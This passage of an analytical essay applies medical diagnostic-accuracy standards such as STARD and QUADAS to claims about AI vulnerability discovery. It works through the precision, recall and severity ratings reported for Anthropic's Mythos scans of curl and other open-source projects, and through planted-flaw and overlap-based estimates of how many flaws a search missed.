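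Some test results are indeterminate, meaning neither positive nor negative, as when calcium buildup makes a CT scan of the heart's arteries unreadable. Authors have to say how they handled these results, because leaving them out usually raises both sensitivity and specificity. The most cautious method counts each one as an error, either a missed case if the reference standard shows disease or a false alarm if it doesn't. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of such heart scans that compared several methods by the area under the curve, a summary of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cautious method gave 0.93, and the others gave between 0.96 and 0.99. Anyone counting software flaws found by AI also has to decide how to treat candidates that reviewers could neither confirm nor reject.

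Authors also include a flow diagram. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* explains that the diagram shows how many participants were at each stage and the reasons for excluding others. Readers can see how many people dropped out between the first test and the final analysis. In a study of scans for appendicitis, 63 of 589 patients had no reference result because the researchers lost contact with them. The researchers recalculated accuracy twice, once as if all 63 had appendicitis and once as if none did, which showed how much the missing results could change the accuracy estimates.

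Readers use the sample size and confidence intervals to judge how far chance could have affected the result. Authors report how many participants they intended to include and how they chose that number, and give a confidence interval for each estimate of accuracy. With 289 clots, the interval for the D-dimer test's sensitivity ran from 91% to 97%. If there had been only 29 clots and the test had detected 27, the sensitivity would have been similar, at 93%, but the interval would have run from 77% to 99%.

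Cross-tabulation means publishing all four cells of the table, so that readers can calculate any measure the paper leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of AI systems that analyze children's breathing sounds, tried to rebuild the table for studies that had omitted it. This is easy if a paper reports sensitivity, specificity and the numbers of ill and healthy patients, but many of the papers reported too little information to do it.

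None of STARD's 30 items covers the cost of a test or the number of attempts. Doctors usually need only one result from a blood test, but an AI developer may run a model 1,000 times on the same program and publish the best result. A standard for capability claims copied from STARD would omit two of the figures that readers need.

### Checklists for reporting and tools for judging quality

A study can satisfy every item in STARD and still be badly biased. For example, authors might openly report that they compared dying patients with healthy students, but the design would still be poor. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes complete reporting of health research, tells readers in *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* not to use STARD to appraise a study's quality, and recommends tools such as QUADAS-2 instead.

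Reviewers use QUADAS-2 to judge the risk of bias in four areas: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and study flow and timing. Tomlinson, Yang and colleagues, in *Piloting QUADAS-3*, call it the most widely used tool of its kind. Its successor, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using the new version begin by describing the ideal trial for their question. They then draw a flow diagram for each study, choose which accuracy estimates to assess, and judge the participants, the index test, the target condition and the analysis.

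Reviewers now also rate each estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one rating (*Quadas-3*, 2026), since a single paper may contain both a sound figure and an unsound one. In the review of the bowel tumor stain, reviewers used the new tool on 28 estimates and rated 20 of them at high risk of bias because of how researchers had selected participants. In each of the four areas, between two and five estimates came with too little information to judge. Reviewers cannot tell whether a study is sound without good reporting, although a well-reported study can still be unsound.

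QUADAS-C is a separate tool for studies that compare tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* notes that the tool covers comparisons between an AI model and a clinician, and between clinicians working with and without AI. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the same patients had both tests and whether the people reading one test knew the result of the other.

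### What STARD-AI added

The 2015 checklist has no items on how developers train an AI system or prepare its data. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended it to studies in which the test being evaluated relies on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* explains that STARD-AI keeps the original principles and adds guidance on where the data came from, how people labeled and prepared them, and how developers built the algorithm. STARD-AI also covers external evaluation (testing the system on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital) and fairness, including whether accuracy differs between groups of patients.

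Medical AI needs these additions partly because developers often begin with the design that distorted results the most in both bias studies. Pavlou and colleagues note that initial tests of image-reading systems typically use separate groups of ill and healthy people, because this is convenient and makes the right answers easier to establish. Patients in a clinic may have several illnesses at once, or a harmless condition that looks like the disease, so a system that did well in the first test may do much worse with them.

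Much of this would also apply to tests of hacking ability. If developers said where their test programs came from, readers could judge whether a model might have seen the programs' flaws during training. External evaluation would mean testing the model on programs the developer had not chosen. But STARD-AI applies to studies with a defined set of cases, and there is no such set when a model searches a web browser for unknown flaws.

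*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that the extension's extra items may discourage authors from using it, and that it will need regular updates as AI changes.

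## Precision: how many reported findings are real

In early November 2026, Anthropic sent 45 vulnerability reports to the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg writes that he and the other maintainers judged five of them to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be "just bugs", and three to be neither. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The reports' precision was 91% if bugs and vulnerabilities both count as real findings, and 11% if only vulnerabilities count.

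Both figures are correct, but a precision figure means little unless the reader knows who decided which findings were real and by what rule. This is why STARD requires authors to describe their reference standard. For software flaws, the reference standard is usually a program that detects crashes, a hired security firm or the software's maintainers.

### What each reference standard can settle

Anthropic's researchers detected crashes with Address Sanitizer. Confirming these crashes requires no judgment, because anyone who has the model's test input can run the tool and see the same crash. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. That is a very good result, though by the rule of three, up to about 2.7% of such reports could still be false.

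However, a crash does not show that an attacker can reach the faulty code from outside or gain anything by doing so. The detector also misses other kinds of error, such as a login page that an attacker can bypass.

A security firm can judge any kind of flaw. The six firms that work for Anthropic reproduce each problem, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. They usually know less than the maintainers about how people use the software and what its designers meant it to withstand. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms' verdicts are sometimes wrong, in either direction. It could measure how often by giving the same few hundred reports to two firms, without showing either firm the other's verdicts.

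Maintainers know what their software is supposed to guarantee, so they can say whether a flaw falls within the project's threat model (the attacks it tries to resist). But their verdicts also depend on policy and workload. Curl's maintainers have been raising the threshold for a low-severity vulnerability because they receive more reports than they can handle, and Stenberg writes that they now dismiss more issues as too unlikely to matter. A year earlier, they would probably have accepted more than 11% of the same 45 reports. Maintainers also have to prepare a public advisory for each vulnerability they accept, which gives tired volunteers a reason to reject reports. Curl reduces this problem by judging reports in public, where anyone can object.

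Attackers also don't care whether a flaw falls within a project's threat model. A maintainer may be right to reject a report of a flaw outside it, even if an attacker could use that flaw to steal data. The maintainer's verdict is therefore not always the best standard for claims about danger, though it usually is for claims about how much an AI model helps defenders.

### From 37,966 candidates to 6,009 valid findings

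The largest public record of AI-found flaws is the dashboard for Anthropic's search of open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone can read. The figures that Anthropic (2026) published on November 2 include these:

| Group | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 6,009 |
| Judged not valid | 367 |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 31,590 |

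Anthropic either passes a candidate to a firm or sends it straight to the maintainers without an independent check, sometimes because they asked for that. If the firm confirms a candidate, the finding goes to the maintainers when someone has time to report it. Anthropic warns that reports sent directly may contain false positives, and it leaves them out of its "true positive rate", which is 94.2% (6,009/6,376).

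The valid findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably not fix, for example because they fall outside the threat model or sit in code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic says it relies on the firms for this figure because maintainers give their opinion only after they receive the report.

This is a reasonable way to measure how often a model reports bugs that don't exist. It is a poor measure of how many new vulnerabilities the model has found, though readers could easily interpret it that way. Many of curl's 36 "just bugs" might have counted as true positives if a firm had reviewed them, since the code was flawed in each case. The 91% from curl is close to Anthropic's 94.2%, and the two figures probably measure much the same thing.

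The 94.2% also combines results from several models. Anthropic's candidates come from Mythos Preview, other models of its class and other Claude models, so the figure is not the precision of any one model.

The security company VulnCheck, which has followed the search since April, doubts the rate itself. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck finds it odd that the rate rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November, even though Anthropic had by then marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419.

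This objection is weaker than it looks, because neither the number of duplicates nor the number of withdrawn entries is a count of false alarms. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that reports the same bug as another of its own findings, so the bug is real but appears twice. Under its definitions, a withdrawn entry may be a retracted claim, but it may also be a bug that others already knew about or an entry that Anthropic replaced after editing the details.

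Duplicates matter to a claim about volume. If all 2,073 duplicates and withdrawn entries had been among the 6,009 valid findings, 3,936 would remain, about a third fewer. That is a worst case, and many of the duplicates were probably among the reports that no firm had reviewed. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in the November update after discovering how many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another.

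KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site that runs its own AI search for software flaws, checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard. It found the individual numbers accurate but disagreed with some of the conclusions, and it noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Its more important criticism of the 94.2% is that the figure covers only about 17% of the candidates.

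The share of candidates judged valid has risen more among reviews since May than the two overall percentages show. By May 22, firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates and judged 1,726 valid. If none of those verdicts has changed, the firms then reviewed another 4,476 and judged 4,283 valid, or 95.7%. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, Anthropic may have sent the firms easier cases, such as memory errors with a crash attached, or the firms may have become more lenient. Anthropic could help readers choose among these explanations by publishing the rate for each model and type of bug.

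### The candidates that no firm has reviewed

Suppose a share *q* of the 31,590 remaining candidates are real by the firms' standard. Overall precision is then

(6,009 + 31,590*q*) / 37,966.

Overall precision is about 16% if none of the remaining candidates are real and about 99% if all of them are. Even if every verdict so far is right, the published figures are consistent with anything in between. Neither extreme is believable, but the plausible range is still wide. If 70% of the remaining candidates were real, in line with the false positive rate of about 30% at Palo Alto Networks, overall precision would be 74%. If half were real, it would be 57%.

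This is the partial verification problem that doctors face when they send mostly patients with abnormal heart scans for an angiogram. Anthropic gives priority to candidates that look critical or highly severe, so the reviewed cases may not be as good a guide to the rest as a random sample would be. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) relays a warning from Echo, which sells software supply chain security, that the 1,900 candidates reviewed by May were unlikely to be a random sample and that their precision might show only how good the best candidates were.

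Anthropic's figures from May imply that the selection for review strongly favored candidates rated as severe. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates as high or critical, and Anthropic reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, or 28%. Subtracting those from the 1,900 leaves only about 148 reviews for the 16,817 candidates with lower ratings, or fewer than one in 100. The subtraction is not exact, because Anthropic's own staff checked a few of the 1,752.

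Yet it does not seem to have raised the precision. Reviewers judged 90.6% of the serious group valid and, by the same subtraction, 139 of the 148 others (94%). Weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives an overall precision of 93%, slightly above the published 90.8%. These numbers do not support Echo's suspicion that severe candidates are the most reliable.

The correction works only if the 148 resemble the other 16,669 candidates with lower ratings. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because somebody chose them for review ahead of almost all the others, perhaps because they came with an obvious crash or concerned an important program. And if Anthropic's candidate total includes reports that its second, filtering agent would discard, the unreviewed candidates are less likely to be real than the reviewed ones, and weighting by severity can't correct for that.

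A random sample would mostly settle the matter. If reviewers draw *n* candidates at random from the pile and find that a share *p* are real, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A sample of 400 candidates would have a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points if half are real, which is the worst case, and 2.9 points if 90% are real. The margin hardly depends on the total number of candidates, so a sample of 400 would work almost as well for 300,000 as for 31,590. The other 6,376 candidates already have verdicts, so the margin for overall precision would be at most about four points. Readers could then tell whether overall precision was closer to 60% or 90%.

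Reviewing a random sample of 400 findings would add about 6% to the reviews the firms have already done, and would take them about two weeks at their average pace since May. Anthropic might object that its reviewers should spend their time on the worst flaws. That was a sensible way to choose cases when the aim was to get software fixed, and critical flaws should still come first, but the sample would add little to the reviewers' work.

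Anthropic could make the sample more useful by sampling from each severity level and type of bug, then weighting the results. It could also ask the maintainers to judge the same findings, which would give readers separate figures for real bugs and vulnerabilities. The figures would still reflect any mistakes the judges made.

### Five findings in curl

Critics of Anthropic often cite an earlier Mythos scan of curl. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says he never got direct access to the model. Someone who had access used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code and gave him the report on May 6. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

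Stenberg was amused by the word "confirmed". The only confirmation was that the model had compared each candidate with the source code a second time. Medical researchers would call this incorporation bias, because the same model was both the test and the reference standard. None of the five findings was a memory error, so a crash detector such as AddressSanitizer could not have shown whether they were real either.

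Curl's security team spent several hours on the list of five findings and accepted one as a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. The team called three others false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability.

One in five is a precision of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. The sample is too small to show whether Mythos is usually right or usually wrong about curl, let alone about other software. Curl is also an unusual project, because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Few easy flaws were left, so precision was likely to be low.

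Even five cases are enough to show that the dashboard's 94% cannot be the share of such reports that curl's maintainers would confirm as vulnerabilities. If it were, the chance of seeing one or no confirmed vulnerabilities in five reports would be about one in 18,000. Part of the difference may come from the code, but the definition of a true positive could account for nearly all of it. A firm working for Anthropic might have classed the three documented shortcomings as real bugs that the maintainer would not fix, which would have made all five findings true positives.

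The rest of the May report supports this reading. It described about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since it had not found noticeably more than earlier tools, but he did not think the model was inventing things. He had a similar complaint about the 45 reports in November, which he thought were of high quality but far too often presented bugs as vulnerabilities. Of those 45, 80% turned out to be just bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in the year.

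Those 45 reports are a better sample than the first five, but still an imperfect one. The confidence interval for the share that were vulnerabilities runs from about 4% to 24%. Anthropic had rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium, so they provide little evidence about its more serious claims. They also came from a service that skips human review by design, which Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes as an optional fast track for projects that want reports as soon as a scan ends. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company set up the service because people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidates.

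Before all the verdicts were in, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports, of which curl had rejected 19, accepted six and not yet assessed nine. Leaving out the nine undecided reports gives a precision of 24%, more than twice the final figure.

A low precision figure can also obscure a finding that matters more than all the others. A researcher at Anthropic used OSS Scanner to discover a flaw in how curl uploads files that could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on the victim's machine. Stenberg considers it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, although he thinks it would be very difficult to exploit. Curl's maintainers would surely accept dozens of "just bugs" to get a report like that one, if they had time to read them all.

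### Severity as a second test of accuracy

A model can correctly identify a flaw but rate its severity wrongly. Most of Anthropic's public claims have been about serious flaws, so errors in severity matter nearly as much as reports of flaws that don't exist.

In the evidence from April, Claude's severity ratings exactly matched the contractors' on 89% of 198 reports, and 98% were within one level on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. But these were the most severe findings, and two people who use mainly the top two levels will often agree by chance. If each rated 85% of the flaws as high and 15% as critical at random, they would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), so 89% is good but not remarkable. The agreement would mean even less if the contractors saw Claude's rating before choosing their own.

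Later comparisons were much less favorable to Mythos's severity ratings. By May, reviewers had judged 1,587 of the findings that Mythos rated high or critical to be valid, but they rated only 1,094 of those (69%) high or critical themselves. Help Net Security reports another comparison, between Mythos's ratings and those from maintainers and independent scoring, for 27 flaws from the same search that had received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

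| Severity | Mythos | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The totals don't show all the changes between levels. Mythos's rating matched the later one for 13 of the 27 flaws, was too high for 13, and was too low for one, in a tool called jq.

VulnCheck's comparison in September supported the same conclusion. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's critical or high ratings, even if those included every finding that the maintainers rated critical or high.

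Two cases show how a model can overrate a flaw's severity. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a system for running long business processes, as critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would first need to control an area of the system that already held a privileged internal credential, and could then affect only workflows they already knew about. Mythos also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical, while an outside firm rated it high. The maintainers rated it medium because the attacker would need the master credential and could only read data. Both of Mythos's ratings seem to reflect a correct reading of the code but not how people set up the system around it.

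The MinIO case also suggests why the April figure was so much better. Hired reviewers start from the same code and report as the model, so they are likely to miss some of the same things. Maintainers have other information, which makes their ratings more believable on the whole, although they may also prefer ratings that do not alarm their users.

Such disagreements would be easier to settle if Anthropic published the reasons for each rating. Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which builds a score from separate judgments, such as whether the attacker needs an account or can attack over a network. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complains that Anthropic lists the ratings of Claude, the firm and the maintainer without these components. The three may even have used different methods. The components would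 show whether Claude had misjudged one fact, such as the need for an account, or had overrated severity throughout. Garrity suspects that better instructions to the model would remove much of the error.

### The projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

In its May update, Anthropic forecast how many of Mythos's findings would prove real and serious. Mythos had rated 6,202 findings high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as both. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and announced that Mythos was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in open-source code.

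The arithmetic is correct (6,202 × 0.624 is about 3,870), and Anthropic said it was assuming the rate would hold. The forecast was also a better claim than April's "thousands" because Anthropic gave the numbers behind it. If the 1,752 had been a random sample, the true total would very probably be within about 120 of the forecast.

The reviewed findings were not a random sample, and another 4,450 had not been reviewed. Reviewers could have eventually confirmed anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544 serious flaws. Anthropic tends to send the worst-looking findings first, so a smaller share of the rest was probably serious. If that share was half the share among the reviewed findings, the total would be about 2,480.

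Using the maintainers' standard would also lower the total. At the rate reviewers found, about 5,620 of the 6,202 findings would be valid. If maintainers agreed with 56% of the serious ratings, the most that Garrity's September percentages allow, about 3,150 would count as serious. Some of those would be bugs that others had already reported. But Anthropic's method also leaves out any serious flaws among the 16,817 candidates that Mythos rated medium or low. If 2% of those were serious, they would add more than 300.

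"Nearly 3,900" was therefore more precise than the evidence allowed, but "thousands" was probably right. The total would fall below 2,000 only if fewer than about one in five of the unreviewed findings were serious, a third of the rate among the reviewed ones. Anthropic could have published the forecast as a range and stated the assumption behind each end.

### What Anthropic's partners say about false positives

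Companies that used Mythos on their own code could be a valuable independent check, because they know the software and have full access to the results. Anthropic's May update says that Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that its team considers the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

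That statement gives no rate for the model or for the humans. For a fair comparison, both would have to search the same code, and the same people would have to judge their reports. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), published four days earlier, explains more about where false positives come from but also gives no rate.

Cloudflare uses a chain of AI agents. Some look for bugs, and a separate one tries to disprove each finding. Later stages merge duplicates and check whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. The share of false reports must differ considerably from stage to stage, so a single "false positive rate" could mean several things. Cloudflare says that Mythos produced fewer vague findings than other models and often supplied working proof, which made it quicker to decide what to fix.

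It also saw consistently more false positives in programs written in C and C++, languages that let programmers manage memory directly. These languages give the model many more places to suspect a memory error than a language such as Rust, which prevents most such errors before the program runs. Carlini and colleagues found memory errors especially easy to verify, but a crash detector helps only after the model has produced an input that causes a crash. Reports with a crash can therefore be nearly always right even if the model's unconfirmed suspicions about the same code are often wrong.

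*Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects, used a later model, Mythos 5, to scan its projects. To prevent a different kind of false alarm, the foundation started each scan from the project's threat model. This should reduce reports like those curl rejected, where the model was right about the code but wrong about what the project promises. The foundation says false positives were low, but again gives no number.

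A precision figure would have to come with an account of how cautious the system was about reporting findings. Cloudflare sets its agents to report too much so that they miss fewer real flaws, and accepts the extra false findings. It could raise its precision just by telling the agents to report only what they were sure of, but they would then leave out some of the real flaws along with the false ones.

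## Recall: how many real flaws are missed

Precision does not measure how many flaws a search missed. Outside firms have judged about 6,000 findings from Anthropic's search of open-source software to be valid, but nobody knows how many flaws the programs contained. If there were 7,000, recall (the share of real flaws found) was 86%, and if there were 60,000, it was 10%.

An empty report is also hard to interpret. According to *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), the code may be clean, the model may have read the flawed code and missed the problem, or the software around the model may have lost the flaw. That software may skip a file to save money, fail to read part of the code, or throw away a correct finding. The paper adds that published evaluations of these systems measure precision, exploitability and cost, but not the flaws lost in this way.

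### Which claims need a recall figure

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026), a comparison of 15 security scanners, argues that an attacker needs only one undetected flaw, while a defender must find them all. On this view, a claim about attack capability doesn't need a recall figure. That is right for existence claims, such as the one about the OpenBSD flaw.

But recall matters if the claim is about how easily an attacker could break into a particular target. If a program has *k* usable flaws and a model finds each independently with probability *r*, the chance that it finds at least one is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With a recall of 10%, this chance is 65% for a program with ten flaws and 10% for a program with one.

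An attacker also benefits only from flaws that the defenders have not already fixed. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 58 that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed. Developers who had used the older model to find and fix flaws in that code would have left all 58 for an attacker with the newer one.

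A claim that software is now safe always needs a recall figure. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and a search has a 90% chance of catching each one. The search will miss two flaws on average and has only a 12% chance of catching all 20.

Pellew and Raza therefore rank scanners by a score that gives recall nine times the weight of precision. Their own company's scanner scores 73.0 on this measure, against 51.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When precision and recall have equal weight, Claude leads by 60.9 to 52.4. The researchers disclose their interest and publish their data, but the reversal is a good reason to report precision and recall separately.

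### Tests on past flaws

The most common way to estimate recall is to give a model old versions of programs that contain flaws people have since found and fixed. *CyberGym* (2025) collected 1,507 such flaws from 188 projects. But in its main task, the agent receives a description of the flaw and has to write an input that triggers it, which mainly tests whether the agent can reproduce a flaw rather than find one.

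A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), gave agents no description of the flaw. Agents had to find a flaw in one of 139 projects, trigger it and fix it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9% of the 920 tasks but fixed the listed flaw in only 22.2%. Agents often found and fixed a different flaw. The 22.2% probably understates recall, because agents did not have to report every flaw they could find and got no credit for finding the listed one without fixing it.

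The list of known flaws is also incomplete. *Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for memory errors. The researchers tested it on 100 CyberGym projects with one listed flaw each, and it found 175 flaws, so at least 75 were not on the list. To save money, they had the system look for flaws only in the file that contained the listed one. They argue that a full search would have found the same listed flaws. But it might have missed some, because Revelio tries to confirm only the suspected flaws it ranks highest, and suspected flaws in other files could have ranked above the listed ones.

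Yang and colleagues gave each model the code change that had introduced a flaw, along with the rest of the program. Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. The researchers counted a flaw as found only if the model explained its cause. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem, so a tester who checked only the file would have counted those as successes.

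Tests on past flaws probably overstate recall for unknown flaws, because they include only flaws that somebody has already found. CyberGym-E2E takes its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on random inputs (a method called fuzzing), so it contains only flaws that cause a detectable crash. Yang and colleagues found that recall averaged nearly three in four for memory errors but only about half for logic errors, a weakness that a test made up entirely of memory errors would miss.

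A high score may also reflect memory instead of skill, because public collections of flaws are likely to be in the training data (*OpenAnt*, 2026). Researchers usually check for this by comparing a model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ends. Shi and colleagues found almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 19.4% of the earlier flaws and 18.8% of the later ones. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 21.7% and 13.0%. That difference could be due to chance, but a test that cannot distinguish a drop of two fifths from chance is only weak evidence against memorization.

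*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this kind of comparison evidence but not proof, because developers state the cut-off dates themselves and later training can blur them. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) instead asked three models to guess from a test program's file name alone whether it was vulnerable. They were right 49.8% to 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. This suggests that they had not memorized the answer list, though they might still have recognized the code. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) found no measurable advantage from possible exposure in a test with 834 Linux kernel samples. An agent with internet access can also look up the flaw without having memorized it. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a CyberGym test set up to prevent that.

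Memory therefore seems to have had a small effect in the tests where researchers looked for it. It is still safest to test with flaws that became public after the model's training ended, and to replace them regularly. New flaws also help when an old test has become too easy for current models. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that by late 2025 his company considered the public tests "totally saturated" (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*).

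### Flaws planted on purpose

Testers who plant the flaws themselves know how many they planted, and no model can have seen the answers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used this method in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours in 2025. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these final counts:

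| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws fixed | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 18 |

DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which would have made recall 77%, and later corrected the total to 63. Its article also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams found, but 43 is 68% of the 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. Readers can easily catch such errors when an organization publishes its counts.

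The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems, so it does not show how many flaws one of them would find. Some of the flaws were also fairly easy to find. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, ran ordinary fuzzing without a language model and found 34 of the 63 flaws. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organizers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find so they could test how well the systems fixed them. For 30 of the 63, the organizers had also pointed out the code change that contained the flaw, so the systems had much less to search.

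Other flaws were harder to catch than they should have been. One flaw crashed the program only after the input was run twice, so systems that tried each input once threw away correct findings. One project took up about a terabyte of disk space when compiled, which probably caused some systems to fail. Recall in the contest therefore depended on good engineering as well as understanding code.

In principle, one could estimate the number of real flaws from the teams' recall on planted ones. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws that the teams had found, more than DARPA's 18. If the teams had also found 86% of the real flaws, there would have been only about 29 in all 24 projects, which is hard to believe for millions of lines of code. Curl was one of the 24, and its maintainers accepted five more vulnerabilities from Anthropic's reports in November 2026 alone, though some may have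 been in newer code. Real flaws that have survived years of review are probably harder to find than planted ones, so recall on planted flaws probably overestimates recall on real ones.

### The overlap between two searches

Testers can also estimate recall without knowing any of the flaws in advance, if two teams search the same program separately. Suppose the first team finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 60, or one third. If it also found one third of all the flaws, the total is 150. Together the teams found 90 different flaws (60 + 50 − 20) out of 150, for an estimated recall of 60%.

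In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* flaws and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab* / *m*.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that biologists use this method to count animals. They catch some, tag them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the software version, in which a company leaves in place the flaws its first team found and checks whether a second team finds them. The estimate is less useful if programmers keep changing the code, because they may add new flaws faster than they fix old ones.

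The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are often false for models. If two models are similar, they will find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Their lists will overlap too much, so the estimated total will be too small and recall will look too high. The table shows how the example changes if the program really has 150 flaws but the teams' lists share 40 instead of 20. The last row uses Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol, where the true total was 265.

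| Searches | Found by each | In common | Estimated total | Estimated recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent teams | 60 and 50 | 20 | 150 | 60% | 60% |
| Teams that think alike | 60 and 50 | 40 | 75 | 93% | 47% |
| Two OpenAI models | 202 and 148 | 144 | 208 | 99% | 78% |

Someone who had only the lists from the two OpenAI models would have concluded that two flaws remained. There were 59.

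Using models from different companies does not fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested eight models from five developers, and all eight missed the same 23 flaws. If their mistakes had been independent, the chance that all eight would miss any given flaw would have been about one in 5,400, and there would probably have been no such flaws.

The estimated total can also be too large. This happens if the teams have few findings in common because one looks mainly for memory errors and the other mainly for logic errors, or if reviewers do not notice that two reports describe the same flaw. A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. If the teams have two findings in common instead of three, the estimated total rises by half.

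Some versions of the method relax the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they allow for some bugs being easier to find and some testers being better. These versions can help when there are several searches to compare, but they cannot reliably count flaws that no searcher can see.

Anthropic could roughly estimate recall for a few programs by measuring how much its findings overlap with those of human auditors or a fuzzer working on the same version of the code. Duplicates among its own findings would be a poor substitute because they come from closely related models. Unless the searchers have very different specialties, readers should treat a recall estimate based on overlap as an upper limit.

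### Negative controls and AISLE's small models

A tool can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. To detect this, testers include negative controls, items known to be free of the flaw. They often use the same code after its maintainers have fixed the flaw. Pellew and Raza instead labeled 120 "traps", pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. In one, a login page passes a visitor's input to a database, but only after a library has made the input harmless.

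AISLE's tests of small models show why these controls matter. Fort first gave eight small, cheap models the FreeBSD function in which Mythos had found a serious flaw, and all eight detected it. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens. On the OpenBSD flaw, only one of eight models gave a full explanation. Qwen3 32B analyzed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

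Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. Two days after the Mythos announcement, he added the patched FreeBSD function to his tests because a reader, Chase Brower, had pointed out that one of the small models still called it vulnerable. In that test, small models wrongly flagged the patched code in 12 of 18 attempts. Only one of the six models, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time on both the patched and unpatched versions.

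Fort founded AISLE, whose system uses models from several developers, so he has a commercial interest in concluding that the system matters most. But he published the models' full answers, including the embarrassing ones, which lets others check his scoring.

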